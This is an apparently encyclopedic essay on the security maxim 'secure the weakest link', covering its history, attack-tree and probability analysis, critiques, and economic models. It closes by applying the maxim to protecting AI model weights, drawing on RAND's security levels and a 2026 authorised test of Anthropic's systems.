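# Secure the weakest link: Schneier's principle and its limits

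## What does "secure the weakest link" mean, and where does it come from?

"Secure the weakest link" is a maxim of security engineering, the practice of building systems that withstand attack. According to the maxim, a system is only as secure as its weakest part, so a defender should find that part and strengthen it first. Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer and security writer, popularized it in *Secrets and Lies* (2000) and *Beyond Fear* (2003). Firewall engineers had published it some years earlier, and the proverb behind it is much older than computers.

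The maxim combines the idea that the weakest part determines the strength of the whole with the advice to spend on that part first. Someone can accept the idea and still doubt the advice, because the weakest part may be very expensive to improve, or attackers may respond to the improvement by doing something worse.

An attack path is a sequence of steps that takes an attacker from outside the system to the goal. For example, an attacker might phone an employee, persuade them to reveal a password, log in and copy the customer database. A threat model describes who the attackers are, what they want and what they can do. The weakest link is the part that a given attacker can defeat most easily, taking into account time, skill, money and the risk of arrest. Defense in depth means using several layers of protection so that the failure of one does not give the attacker the goal. The maxim fits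 such a system a little awkwardly, because an attacker who gets through the weakest layer still has to beat the others.

### From chains of reasoning to firewalls

An early printed form of the idea concerns logic and involves no attacker. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, in *Of Reasoning* (1785), wrote that the evidence for the conclusion of a chain of reasoning can be "no greater than that of the weakest link". A phrase dictionary's entry on *the weakest link* traces the figurative use to this sentence, though it dates the book to 1786. Reid's claim sets only an upper limit, because a conclusion can be much less certain than its weakest step if several steps are doubtful.

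The proverb in its familiar wording seems to be Victorian. In *Proverb Question*, a query to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Shapiro (2005) reported finding "A chain is no stronger than its weakest link" no earlier than 1861. Baker (2005), replying under the same title, supplied a near match from a business manual with a copyright date of 1852. In it, Edwin Freedley compared merchants' engagements to a chain, because merchants default more often through other people's weakness than through their own.

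The maxim had appeared in computer security by 1995. *Building Internet Firewalls*, a handbook for engineers who put barriers between a private network and the internet, covers it in a short section titled *Weakest Link*. The section compares security to a chain and to a wall that is only as strong as its weakest point. Unlike Reid's version, it includes an opponent, since smart attackers look for the weak point and concentrate on it. The handbook advises removing weak points where possible, watching the ones that remain, and spreading attention evenly so that no part is much less secure than another.

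The slogan makes it easy to forget that some link will always be the weakest, so the aim is to make that link strong enough for the risk. If a site's operators worry more about network attacks than about burglars, they can reasonably let physical security be the weakest link, provided they don't neglect it altogether. Guarding Telnet (remote login) while ignoring FTP (file transfer) makes no sense, because the two carry similar risks. On this reading, a weak part matters only to the extent that someone is likely to attack it.

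### Why Schneier took it up

Schneier came to the maxim after changing his mind about cryptography. His earlier book, *Applied Cryptography*, had presented mathematics as enough to keep secrets safe, and in the preface to *Secrets and Lies* he reports that readers took cryptography for "magic security dust". Working as a consultant, he found that the weak points in clients' systems were in the hardware, software, networks and people rather than in the mathematics. Bad programming or one poorly chosen password could make an excellent cipher irrelevant.

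The cases behind this appear in a June 1999 conference talk, *Security in the Real World* (Schneier, 1999). Schneier described products in which the window for typing a secret key saved the user's last entry, in code far from any security functions. The Netscape browser had a flawed random number generator, so its keys were bad however good the algorithm that used them. A perfect copy of PGP, a program for encrypting email, would not help a user whose computer had a hidden keystroke recorder. A shared machine with a thousand users might be only as secure as the worst of their passwords. The list is a consultant's collection rather than a survey, and Schneier told the audience that it was in no order of frequency. It supports the claim that good mathematics is not enough, but the talk gives no numbers on how often each of the other parts fails.

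The talk closed with an image. Good cryptography resembles one enormous stake in the ground, and an enemy will simply walk round it.

By April 2000, Schneier had turned the image into advice. In his magazine column *The Process of Security* (Schneier, 2000), he listed "Secure the Weakest Link" among his principles and told readers to spend their budgets on the biggest problems and the largest vulnerabilities. He used the stake again, this time for computer security measures in general, and added a remedy: "Try to build a broad palisade." The wording is loose because it does not distinguish weak links from big problems, even though a flimsy lock on an empty shed is a weak link without being much of a problem.

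The same list includes "Provide Defense in Depth", with the example of using a firewall, an intrusion detection system and strong authentication on important servers, so that the failure of one product does not mean total insecurity. The chain appears under another heading, "Embrace Simplicity", where Schneier argues that a simpler system has fewer links to break. So Schneier did not offer the maxim as a complete policy, even in the text that turned it into an instruction. Both principles are also among the ten in chapter 24 of *Secrets and Lies* (2000, reissued in 2015), according to *The Security Processes*, a reader's summary on Schneier's website. Elsewhere in the book, Schneier compares security to an onion and then, two paragraphs later, to a chain, and apologizes for the mixed metaphors.

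Later in 2000, McGraw and Viega, two software security specialists at the consultancy Cigital, put the maxim first among ten principles for programmers. *Software security principles* (McGraw and Viega, 2000) explains it by comparing a bank with a convenience store. The bank holds more money, but robbers are more likely to hold up the store because the bank has guards, bulletproof glass and a vault. Someone who owned both should therefore hire guards for the store before adding doors to the vault.

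In software, they argued, cryptography usually corresponds to the bank. Even if a network connection used keys that experts already considered incredibly weak, an attacker who wanted its data would probably target the computer at one end instead. A buffer overflow there (a bug in which overlong input overwrites a program's memory) could expose the data before encryption or after decryption. They also argued that attackers generally try the applications visible through a firewall rather than the firewall itself.

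McGraw and Viega also turned the advice into a procedure. An engineer should carry out a risk analysis, deal with the most serious risk first rather than the one that is easiest to fix, and move on once another component becomes the bigger risk. Since this could go on forever, they proposed stopping when every component is within the threshold of acceptable risk. That rule is close to the firewall handbook's "strong enough" and has the same weakness, because it depends on the threshold, which McGraw and Viega leave engineers to define by whatever metrics they like. A month later they used the bank example again, this time to recommend defense in depth. They reconciled the two principles by applying the weakest-link rule only to components whose protective functions do not overlap.

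### Weakest for whom?

The bank and the store are separate targets, so the comparison works for a robber who wants cash and does not care whose it is. But a gang that wants the contents of one particular vault gains nothing from a poorly guarded shop.

Two examples from Schneier's 1999 talk lead to the same point. He asked the audience to picture a house with secure doors and windows, then described art thieves in California who cut through the walls with a chainsaw. Whether a house is secure depends on what is inside and who wants it. The wall was the weakest link for those thieves, but for a casual burglar it may be the spare key under a flowerpot. Schneier also described a slot machine, which is fairly safe on the casino floor among guards and cameras. A casino that lent the same machine to a player for a month would be taking a much bigger risk.

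Schneier and the security engineer Marcus Ranum once estimated that stealing the master key of VeriSign, a company that vouches for the identity of websites, would cost about $50 million, because that was roughly what it would take to buy the company. A sufficiently rich attacker could do this but a bored student could not, and a better lock on the server room would not prevent it.

By 2004 Schneier was stating the principle outright. He told Network Computing that securing the weakest point "depends on the profile of your attacker" (*Conversations in Security*, 2004). An attacker with plenty of time and little money calls for different defenses from one who has plenty of both, and the attacker's expertise also changes which parts are weak. Schneier added that companies tended to secure whatever was obvious. Arce had already observed in *The weakest link revisited* (2003) that most people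 in information security agree that an architecture is only as strong as its weakest link, but usually cannot agree on which link that is. Some of them probably have different attackers in mind, and without a threat model "the weakest link" does not refer to anything definite.

The weakest link can also move, and chapter 8 of *Beyond Fear* argues that a defender has to keep track of it, according to the review *Beyond Fear, Bruce Schneier* on Schneier's website. A good example from the book is car theft. In countries such as Russia, carjackings increased as devices that stop thieves from hot-wiring the ignition became common. The weakest link had moved from the ignition switch to the driver. Total thefts may have fallen, but drivers were less safe. Schneier (2005) reprinted the example in *Security Risks of Biometrics* after news that a gang in Malaysia had cut off a driver's finger to get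 past a fingerprint lock.

The owner followed the maxim by finding and strengthening the weakest link, and ended up exposed to a worse crime. Before paying for an improvement, a defender therefore needs to ask what the attacker will do next and how much harm that will cause.

### Are people the weakest link?

Many security professionals consider the user the weakest link, a view Schneier helped spread. *The Human Factor*, a chapter of *Secrets and Lies*, says that people are often the weakest link and are "chronically responsible for the failure of security systems". Kevin Mitnick, a famous hacker, testified to a US Senate committee that he had gotten more passwords by tricking people than by cracking them.

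Angela Sasse, a researcher at University College London, and her colleagues Brostoff and Weirich accepted in *Transforming the "Weakest Link"* (2001) that users figure in many breaches, but argued that calling users the weakest link blames them for what designers have done to them. In one of their examples, an aircraft designer needs six systems, each with its own strong password that must be changed every month. After missing a deadline because she could not recall one, she keeps a list under her mouse mat, where an industrial spy working as a cleaner finds it. Sasse and Anne Adams had made a related complaint in *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), that hackers seemed to pay more attention to the human link than security designers did.

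The 2001 paper used data from the telecoms company BT. Security staff there believed that a few careless "repeat offenders", who asked for six or more password resets a month, were causing the rise in resets. Sasse and colleagues checked six months of helpdesk logs and found that ordinary users accounted for 91.7 percent of resets. In a separate questionnaire, 144 employees reported an average of 16 passwords each. Interviews suggested that forced password changes made matters worse, because people desperate for something they could remember chose passwords that were easier to guess.

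These figures count forgotten passwords, so they cannot show how often an attacker got in through a user. They do undermine the idea that the trouble lies with a careless minority. The maxim's advice to spend on the weakest link leaves open whether to train the aircraft designer or to give her one login for all six systems. Schneier argued in a 2000 column that only user education could defend against social engineering, the use of deception to get people to give access away. Sasse and colleagues wanted passwords redesigned to suit human memory and people's actual work, with education as a supplement. McGraw and Viega proposed removing helpdesk staff's power to reveal or reset passwords, so that a caller could not persuade them with a sob story. People who forgot a password would instead use a web page that asked questions they had answered in advance.

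Researchers now largely accept that security should be designed around users' capabilities, but some still call users the weakest link. *More is Not the Answer* (Herley, 2016) says this approach to design is no longer controversial, then calls users "the notoriously weakest link in many security chains".

Recent breach data partly supports both sides. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, mostly from the year to October 2025, and finds that people unintentionally contributed to 62 percent of them. This category is broad, so it shows that a person played some part in the breach, not that the person was the attacker's easiest way in.

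Attackers, however, most often first got in through software flaws, which accounted for 31 percent of breaches, up from 20 percent a year before. Phishing (deceptive messages) accounted for 16 percent, and pretexting, in which the attacker keeps up a false story in live conversation, for 6 percent. Abuse of stolen credentials fell from 22 percent to 13, partly because the counting method changed; under the old method it would have been 16. Verizon's announcement, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point* (2026), says this was the first time in the report's 19 years that software flaws had overtaken stolen credentials. Attackers also use stolen credentials after they get in, and 39 percent of breaches involve them at some stage. People have not become hard to fool, either. In simulated attacks, lures by phone and text message succeeded 40 percent more often than lures by email.

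So a blanket statement that users are the weakest link seems harder to defend now than it was in 2000. But people also contribute to the software figure. Verizon examined a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and about 80 percent of those under near-daily attack had been in the public catalog since before 2024. Fixes are often delayed because staff are overloaded. The median organization had 16 flaws from the list to patch in 2025, up from 11 the year before, and organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of the listed flaws found on their systems. Someone could call the administrators who didn't fully fix the rest the weakest link, but Sasse's objection would apply to them too.

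## When is a system only as strong as its weakest part?

A system is only as strong as its weakest part when an attacker needs to beat just one part and can choose which. When the attacker has to beat several, the strength of each one counts. Most systems combine both arrangements, and engineers use a diagram called an attack tree to work out how strong the whole system is.

### The cheapest way in

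In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) drew an attack tree for a safe. The goal of opening the safe is at the top, and the ways to achieve it are underneath. A thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. Any one of these is enough, so Schneier calls the goal an OR node. Eavesdropping on the combination is an AND node, because the thief has to get the owner to say it and be listening at the time.

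An analyst estimates the cost of each step at the bottom of the tree and works upward. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches. The figure at the top is the cost of the cheapest complete attack.

Suppose a house has a front door that would hold up a burglar for 100 hours and a window that would hold for 5. The burglar needs only one way in, so the house resists for 5 hours. Doubling the strength of the door doesn't change that. Each hour added to the window adds an hour to the whole house, until the window also takes 100 hours. After that, strengthening the window alone adds nothing.

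Now suppose the burglar has to get through the door and then open a cabinet that takes 5 hours, for a total of 105 hours. Doubling the cabinet's strength raises the total to 110, while doubling the door's raises it to 205. The cabinet is the weakest link, but the owner has no particular reason to start with it and should buy extra hours wherever they cost least. The burglar also has a weakest-link problem, because if any step in an AND node is impossible, the whole attack is too. The owner therefore needs to find only one step to block.

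Schneier's attack tree for a safe shows how quickly strengthening one part can stop making the whole more secure. In one version of the tree, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. Suppose the owner pays that person more, so that a bribe would now cost $80,000. The cheapest attack would then be to hire thugs to threaten the person, for $60,000. Raising the cost of bribery by $60,000 therefore raises the cost of the cheapest attack by only $40,000. The figures are invented, but the same thing happens whenever a second way in is not much harder than the first.

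### When attacks can fail

Measuring security in hours makes sense when a burglar will get in eventually. Probabilities work better for attacks that either succeed or fail, as many do. Suppose a system has three parts, and attacks on them succeed with probabilities 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 respectively. Suppose also that the parts fail independently, so the failure of one doesn't change the probability that another fails.

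If the parts are alternative ways in, an attacker who tries all three succeeds unless every part holds. The chance of success is 1 - (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95), or about 0.19. That is nearly twice the chance against the weakest part alone, so "only as strong as its weakest part" is too optimistic. Closing off the weakest part completely reduces the risk to about 0.10, but closing off one of the others instead still reduces it to about 0.15. The number of parts can matter more than the quality of any one of them. With twenty ways in, each at 0.05, the attacker succeeds 64 percent of the time. The maxim is exactly right only when the attacker gets a single attempt and uses it on the part at 0.1.

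If the same parts are layers, the attacker has to beat all of them, so the chances multiply to 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00025, or one in 4,000. Halving any of the three numbers halves the result, so there is again no special reason to spend the budget on the weakest part. The product is correct only if the failures are independent, and layers that share a flaw can be much easier to beat.

The difficulties of the layers also multiply only if the attacker can't test the layers one at a time. A lock with three dials of ten digits each has 1,000 combinations, and a thief may have to try all of them. But if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, the thief can solve the dials separately, and their difficulties add up to at most 30 tries instead of multiplying.

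Saltzer (1975), in *Case Studies of Protection System Failures*, described a very similar failure on an early shared computer, which compared a typed password with the stored one character by character and stopped at the first mismatch. A user worked out how to place a guess in memory so that its first character lay at the end of one page (a block of memory loaded as a unit) and the rest lay on the next. After a failed guess, the user timed how long it took to read the next page. A quick read meant that the computer had already loaded that page to check the second character, so the first must have been right. The user could then shift the password along by one place to test the next character. For a password of eight letters, this cuts the maximum number of guesses from about 209 billion to 208.

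Attackers often get this kind of feedback without any trick. Someone who owns a copy of a program can attack its defenses one by one in private, for as long as it takes.

### Is the maxim a fallacy?

Jaap-Henk Hoepman, a computer scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, thinks the saying is plain wrong. In *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, Hoepman argues that properly designed secure systems are never chains. Engineers build in redundancy, as they do with planes that can land after losing an engine. A house may have a burglar alarm as well as locks on all its doors and windows, so an intruder who breaks a lock still has to deal with the alarm. Hoepman would rather compare security to a wall that people shoot at. Sometimes one hole is big enough to crawl through, but usually the attacker needs more.

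By Hoepman's own account, though, the house is as weak as its weakest lock combined with the alarm. In an attack tree, the locks form an OR node, which an AND node joins to the alarm. So the burglar will still choose the weakest lock.

Another of his examples fits the simple rule less well. Suppose criminals break the smart card of an electronic purse and give themselves extra money. Software that compares the card's spending with its recorded balance can detect this, and shops' card readers can then refuse the card. This monitoring doesn't prevent the initial fraud, so it isn't a layer of defense if the goal at the top of the attack tree is to cheat once, but it may be the most important layer if the goal is to make a living from doctored cards.

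Hoepman reasonably worries that people who hear about one clever hack will assume the whole system is insecure. But the claim that good systems are never only as strong as their weakest part seems too strong, unless Hoepman makes this part of the definition of "properly designed". Netscape's faulty random number generator is a counterexample.

TaoSecurity's *Mesh vs Chain*, a 2007 blog post, quotes the security engineer Nate Lawson's distinction between a chain of checks that rely on one another's results and a mesh of interlocking checks. Cutting any link breaks the chain, but a mesh holds after several cuts. Lawson also separated the mesh from defense in depth, in which a defender falls back from one position to the next. For example, an administrator might confine a web server to one directory so that an intruder who takes over the server still can't reach the rest of the machine. In a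 mesh, all the checks are active at once, with no position to fall back to. That sounds a lot like the dial lock without the clicks, since an attacker who beats one check keeps no progress. Lawson considered the design extremely common in cryptography and hard to build into networks.

McGraw and Viega had already allowed for such cases by limiting the maxim to protections that do not overlap. In their example, a company relies on its firewall and lets its application server talk to its database without encryption. Encrypting that traffic adds an overlapping layer, because an intruder who gets past the firewall can no longer just read the data. The new layer has its own weakest link, the servers that store the data unencrypted. McGraw and Viega added that the intruder would probably break into one of those servers rather than break the encryption.

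Little disagreement remains about structure, since Schneier's tree can represent both Hoepman's house and McGraw and Viega's bank, and all four writers could agree on the calculation. They differ on which case they consider normal, and none of them has counted how many real systems have enough overlap to survive the loss of a part.

The maxim does need rewording for a mixed system, because security there depends on the easiest attack path, not the easiest part to defeat. Suppose the house with the 100-hour door and the 5-hour window also has an alarm that takes 10 hours to disable. The alarm covers the door and the window but not an old coal chute, which takes 12 hours to force. The window is still the easiest part to defeat, but getting in through it also requires disabling the alarm, for a total of 15 hours, so the burglar will use the chute. Reinforcing the window, as the maxim taken literally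 advises, would not make the house any harder to break into.

### Fix it now or wait for an attack?

The owner of that house knew how long everything would take to break, which real defenders rarely do. Schneier accepted that the person drawing an attack tree may forget an attack, and advised giving the tree to someone else to extend, over several months if necessary. McGraw and Viega's *Defense in Depth* similarly advised against letting a system's designers also analyze it. But a forgotten attack may be the easiest one, and the defender may not learn of it until someone uses it.

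Böhme and Moore (2010) call their model of this situation the iterated weakest link. A company owns an asset worth $1 million that earns 5 percent. It faces 25 threats and can block each one with a matching defense. The company knows what the defenses cost but can only roughly estimate the attacker's costs. It expects the cheapest attack to cost $15,000, the next $16,000, and so on. The attacker knows the true costs and carries out the cheapest unblocked attack, but only if it is profitable. Each successful attack costs the company $25,000.

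Böhme and Moore compared a company that can invest in defenses only once with one that can add defenses in every round, after seeing what the attacker did.

| Uncertainty about attack costs | None (0) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One chance to invest** | | | | |
| Best number of defenses | 11 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Rounds with an attack | 0% | 2.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Return on security spending | 51.5% | 31.2% | – | – |
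| **Repeated chances** | | | | |
| Best number of defenses at the start | 11 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Rounds with an attack | 0% | 6.1% | 15.7% | 32.7% |
| Return on security spending | 51.5% | 52.8% | 35.2% | 18.9% |

The figure of 11 follows if the attacker gains what the company loses. Once the eleven cheapest attacks are blocked, the next one costs $26,000 and brings in $25,000, so the attacker would lose money on it. If the company is slightly unsure of its estimates, it's worth buying one extra defense. If it is very unsure and has only one chance to choose its defenses, it can't tell which threats to block, so it blocks none and accepts an attack in every round.

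A company that can invest repeatedly can start with fewer defenses and let the attacker find the weakest link. At an uncertainty of 1, it suffers more attacks than a company that invests only once, but it wastes less money on unnecessary defenses and its return is much higher. Böhme and Moore conclude that some breaches are a side effect of sensible spending, not a sign of incompetence. Waiting is less attractive if defenses have large upfront costs that the company cannot recover. When Böhme and Moore added such costs to the model, moderately uncertain companies put more defenses in place in advance.

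Böhme and Moore's real-world example is British card fraud. When UK banks replaced signatures with chip and PIN, fraud in shops fell, and so did domestic losses from lost or stolen cards, as the banks had expected. But criminals kept cloning British cards and used them at foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection. Fraud in which the criminal never presents a card, as in online purchases, rose much further than the banks had forecast. Many banks then began introducing readers that check PINs for online payments too. The pattern fits the model well, but Böhme and Moore give no amounts, so we can't tell whether the banks saved money by reacting instead of protecting everything at once.

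The banks could learn this way because a single card fraud is a small loss and the bank usually finds out about it. In the model, too, an attack costs only 2.5 percent of the asset's value, and the company sees which threat the attacker used. Waiting for an attack is unacceptable when the first successful one could destroy the asset or do irreversible harm. For example, changing the locks after a secret recipe is stolen does not make the recipe secret again. Waiting is also useless if the company would never notice the theft, because it would learn nothing about its weakest link.

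Böhme and Moore point out that their model covers only the defender's own costs. A company may save money by waiting to secure its servers, while criminals use those servers to send spam to strangers.

### When the parts belong to different people

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Varian uses city walls to illustrate three ways a group's security can depend on its members' efforts. It can depend on the sum of their efforts, as with a wall that everyone helps to build; on the smallest effort (the weakest-link case), as with a wall that is only as good as its lowest point; or on the largest effort, as with several walls of which only the highest matters. In Varian's model, the person with the least to gain relative to cost determines security in the weakest-link case. In the other two cases, the person with the most to gain relative to cost does all the work and everyone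 else free-rides.

In *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance*, Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2025) looked for this kind of dependence by simulating 5,000 companies, 200 insurers and 50 ransomware gangs, which lock up victims' data and demand payment. In each round, a company invests in security, buys insurance or does nothing, whichever minimizes its expected loss. Each gang then picks 100 companies at random and attacks if it can afford to and the attack looks profitable.

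When the companies made their own choices, they lost everything in all 100 runs. A rule that made them spend at least 1 percent of their wealth on security in every round didn't save them either, though they now spent most of the money on security instead of ransoms. With a 2 percent minimum, the attacks soon stopped, and the companies kept a sizeable part of their wealth and spent less on security in total than under the 1 percent rule. Higher minimums also stopped the attacks but wasted money.

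The difference was mostly in timing. Under both rules, the average company eventually had a better than 70 percent chance of stopping an attack. That took about 600 rounds with the 1 percent minimum. With the 2 percent minimum it took about 10, and at that point the gangs were still too poor to attack well-protected companies.

Hastings and Sethumadhavan take this as evidence that security is a weakest-link game. The gangs live off weak companies until they are rich enough to attack strong ones, so the weak companies determine what happens to everyone. The simulation supports the idea that one company's poor security can hurt another, but "weakest link" seems like the wrong name for it. A gang in the simulation cannot see how well a particular company is protected, so it goes by the average, which one careless company among 5,000 would barely change.

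This looks closer to Varian's case in which efforts add up. Varian also found that voluntary effort always falls short in that case. In a weakest-link game, identical defenders can reach the best level without being forced, so the success of a compulsory minimum, if anything, counts slightly against the weakest-link reading. A more direct test would be to exempt a few companies from the 2 percent rule and see whether the rest still collapsed.

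*Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* treats the "weakest target" game as separate from the weakest-link game. The name fits the story of the robbers who choose the convenience store over the bank, since the bank benefits from having a weak neighbor. But in the simulation, the robbers use the store's money to pay for a raid on the bank.

The 2 percent figure should not be taken as a recommendation for real companies. Hastings and Sethumadhavan do not claim that their model is realistic in detail, and most of their runs leave out economic growth. When they let companies' wealth grow by 1 percent or more per round, growth outpaced the ransoms even though defenses fell to nothing. The simulation also leaves out the most obvious way one company's weakness can hurt another, which is a breach at a supplier that lets the attacker into customers' systems.

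## Does the maxim hold for the theft of AI model weights?

Model weights are the learned numbers that encode what an AI model can do, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Weight theft looks like the best case for the maxim, because a thief needs only one complete copy and the owner can't take it back. Strong protection on the main servers does little good if a poorly guarded backup exists elsewhere.

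In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organization RAND worked out what protecting weights would take, and its researchers were still building on that framework in 2026. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, but RAND put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief with the weights would also need to know the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), but might be able to infer it from the weights. The thief could then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

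RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models came from Meta and Mistral. Because such a leak can't be undone, a developer guarding weights can't wait for an attack to reveal its weakest link, as the company in Böhme and Moore's analysis could.

### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at leading AI companies. It listed 38 attack vectors, or methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine categories. The methods range from exploiting software flaws and stealing passwords to bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins.

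With the experts' help, RAND scored each method from 1 to 5 for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. The score shows roughly how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average tech company with basic defenses. RAND then used the scores to sort defenses into five security levels. A defense first appears at the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the method it blocks, which in practice means a score above 1.

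| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Main emphasis | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Modern off-the-shelf products | – |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | No blind spots | – |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Fewer people and programs with access | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Protections built into hardware | 4 |
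| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation | 8 |

Eight of the 38 methods are probably infeasible for the first three classes of attacker but feasible for state-backed groups. A company that worries only about criminals and its own staff can therefore ignore those eight methods. Schneier said that the weakest point depends on the attacker, and defenders can look it up in RAND's scores.

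The maxim appears most clearly in RAND's comparison of attack categories. Extra spending on defenses against one category cannot make up for a gap in another, because attackers can often use different categories as independent paths to the weights. Better protection against malicious software, for example, does not stop an attacker from bribing an employee.

RAND has a category for ways of bypassing the main defenses, which includes stealing a less secure extra copy of the weights. A researcher might make a temporary copy and forget to delete it, or a training run might leave saved versions behind. At Uber, attackers got user data from backups in a less secure environment. The security team may not know that such a copy exists, and then its attack tree is missing the easiest way in. At SL2, a company therefore has to prevent unprotected copies or search its network for them regularly. At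 SL3, it keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and several people, including a senior executive, have to approve each new copy.

The scores are rough, since RAND describes them as a "center of mass" of opinion and not a true average. Experts mostly agreed about digital attacks and less capable attackers, but disagreed much more about spying, physical access, suppliers and what states can do. RAND also cautions against ranking attacks by price. A way to take over the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has one can reuse it for far less. The defender can't see which tools a state already has, so it can't tell which link is cheapest for that state to break.

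### Assuming that some defenses will fail

At SL2, RAND's main concern is to leave no blind spots, so a company should apply standard good practice everywhere and prioritize defenses against the most common attacks, such as those on email and passwords. RAND generally advises finishing one level before paying for the next, because costs rise steeply. This approach is close to the firewall handbook's advice to spread attention evenly.

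SL2 deliberately excludes insider threats, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company could therefore meet SL2 in full while knowing that insiders were its weakest link.

SL3 adds insiders to the threats a defender must guard against, and much of the work is removing links rather than strengthening them. RAND suggests that at most 50 people should have direct access to the weights on an isolated network, and at most 20 should be able to copy them. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless access is limited to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. An insider can now also be an AI model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes weight security among its measures for blocking harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend.

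At SL3, RAND also assumes that attackers will have access or abilities that nobody foresaw. They may know of a software flaw that no one else has found, or have studied the system for longer than its builders. Strengthening the weakest known link doesn't help against an unknown one, so RAND requires two independent layers. It counts layers as independent if the company believes each would stay secure even if all the others were completely undermined.

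This is stricter than buying two security products. Experts told RAND that even in systems with several layers, a few people in operations or the legal department may have emergency access to all the encryption keys. An attacker who takes over one of their accounts gets past every layer that depends on those keys. RAND's SL5 does not allow such overrides for the weights, so a company that loses a key also loses the data it protects.

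Testers have to attack each layer separately, and the system fails the review if either layer fails, even if the other would have kept the weights safe. So RAND applies a weakest-link rule to a layered defense. This seems sensible, because otherwise a company could lose one layer without noticing and go on relying on the other. But both layers could pass and still share an undiscovered flaw, which would make their failures correlated.

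SL4 requires four independent layers and SL5 requires eight. RAND says the number increases because states can draw on a large stock of undiscovered flaws, but gives no calculation for these numbers. The experts disagreed here too, with some thinking the SL3 measures would stop every attacker and others thinking nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

Another of RAND's measures, limiting how much data can leave the protected area, makes many attack paths harder at once, so defenders can use it without knowing which link is weakest. Large models take up a terabyte or more, so a thief usually has to get a huge amount of data out, however they got in. At SL4, RAND would use hardware such as low-capacity cables to limit all the data leaving in a year to around 5 percent of the size of the weights.

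The limit has to apply to everyone's combined total. In one of RAND's examples for SL3, approved researchers may each take out 1 gigabyte a month. One researcher would need about 83 years to remove a one-terabyte model, but 50 researchers, the maximum in the example, could do it in 20 months. Together they could remove 60 percent of the model a year, far above the 1 percent total that RAND suggests for the same arrangement. RAND also recommends treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are, because compressed copies still work well and part of a model may be enough.

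Even a strict limit on how much data can leave the system wouldn't stop someone from stealing the hardware or training an imitation on the model's answers. Experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap in practice, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

### A weak part that may lead nowhere

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had reached internal systems at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in under 12 hours. According to Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, Cathedral ran the test under Anthropic's program for outside security researchers. The agents got in through other companies' software for administration, sales, HR and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached data including salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts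 and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed that the agents had accessed a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems, but said they never reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the implications for national security and of not disclosing all of its testing. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to the absolute minimum, in line with good research practice. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), a Peruvian news story that draws on a Washington Post report, adds that Anthropic said it had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws.

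If Anthropic is right about what the agents reached, its business software was a weak part of the company but not necessarily a way to the weights. Fixing that software would protect employees' privacy but might not make the weights any safer. RAND makes the same distinction in its scoring, which doesn't count running code on a random company device as a success unless it helps the attacker get closer to the weights.

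But the incident is poor evidence that the weights were safe, because neither side's published account describes an attempt to reach them. Attackers can also use an unimportant system to reach an important one. The criminals who stole customer data from the retailer Target first broke into a heating and air-conditioning contractor that had access to Target's network. Salary details and internal messages could similarly help an attacker choose an employee to bribe or deceive.

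A company can't ignore a weak part of its systems just because it holds nothing valuable. It has to trace where an attacker could go from there, and repeat this whenever an employee connects a new application. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI coding startup Cognition, said that connecting outside applications to company systems was already an enormous problem for everyone, according to Crónica Viva.

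### What if the methods leak?

A rival might not need the weights if it could learn how a developer trains its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to these methods, or "algorithmic insights". They are valuable because they save so much computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved, about every eight months, the computing power a language model needed to reach a given performance.

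Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 attack vectors. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are also in documents, chat messages and people's heads. An employee might reveal a method in casual conversation or a conference talk. The experts the researchers consulted considered human intelligence threats, such as spying through employees, highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Limiting the flow of data hardly helps when a secret can be told in a sentence, so the main defense is compartmentalization, in which few people know the whole method.

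Guarding the weights is still useful if the methods leak. Stolen weights are a finished model, but a thief with only the methods still has to find the data and chips and pay for the training. Guarding the weights therefore keeps the model from a criminal gang that could afford to run a large model but not to train one. It may only delay a state or a rival company with plenty of chips.

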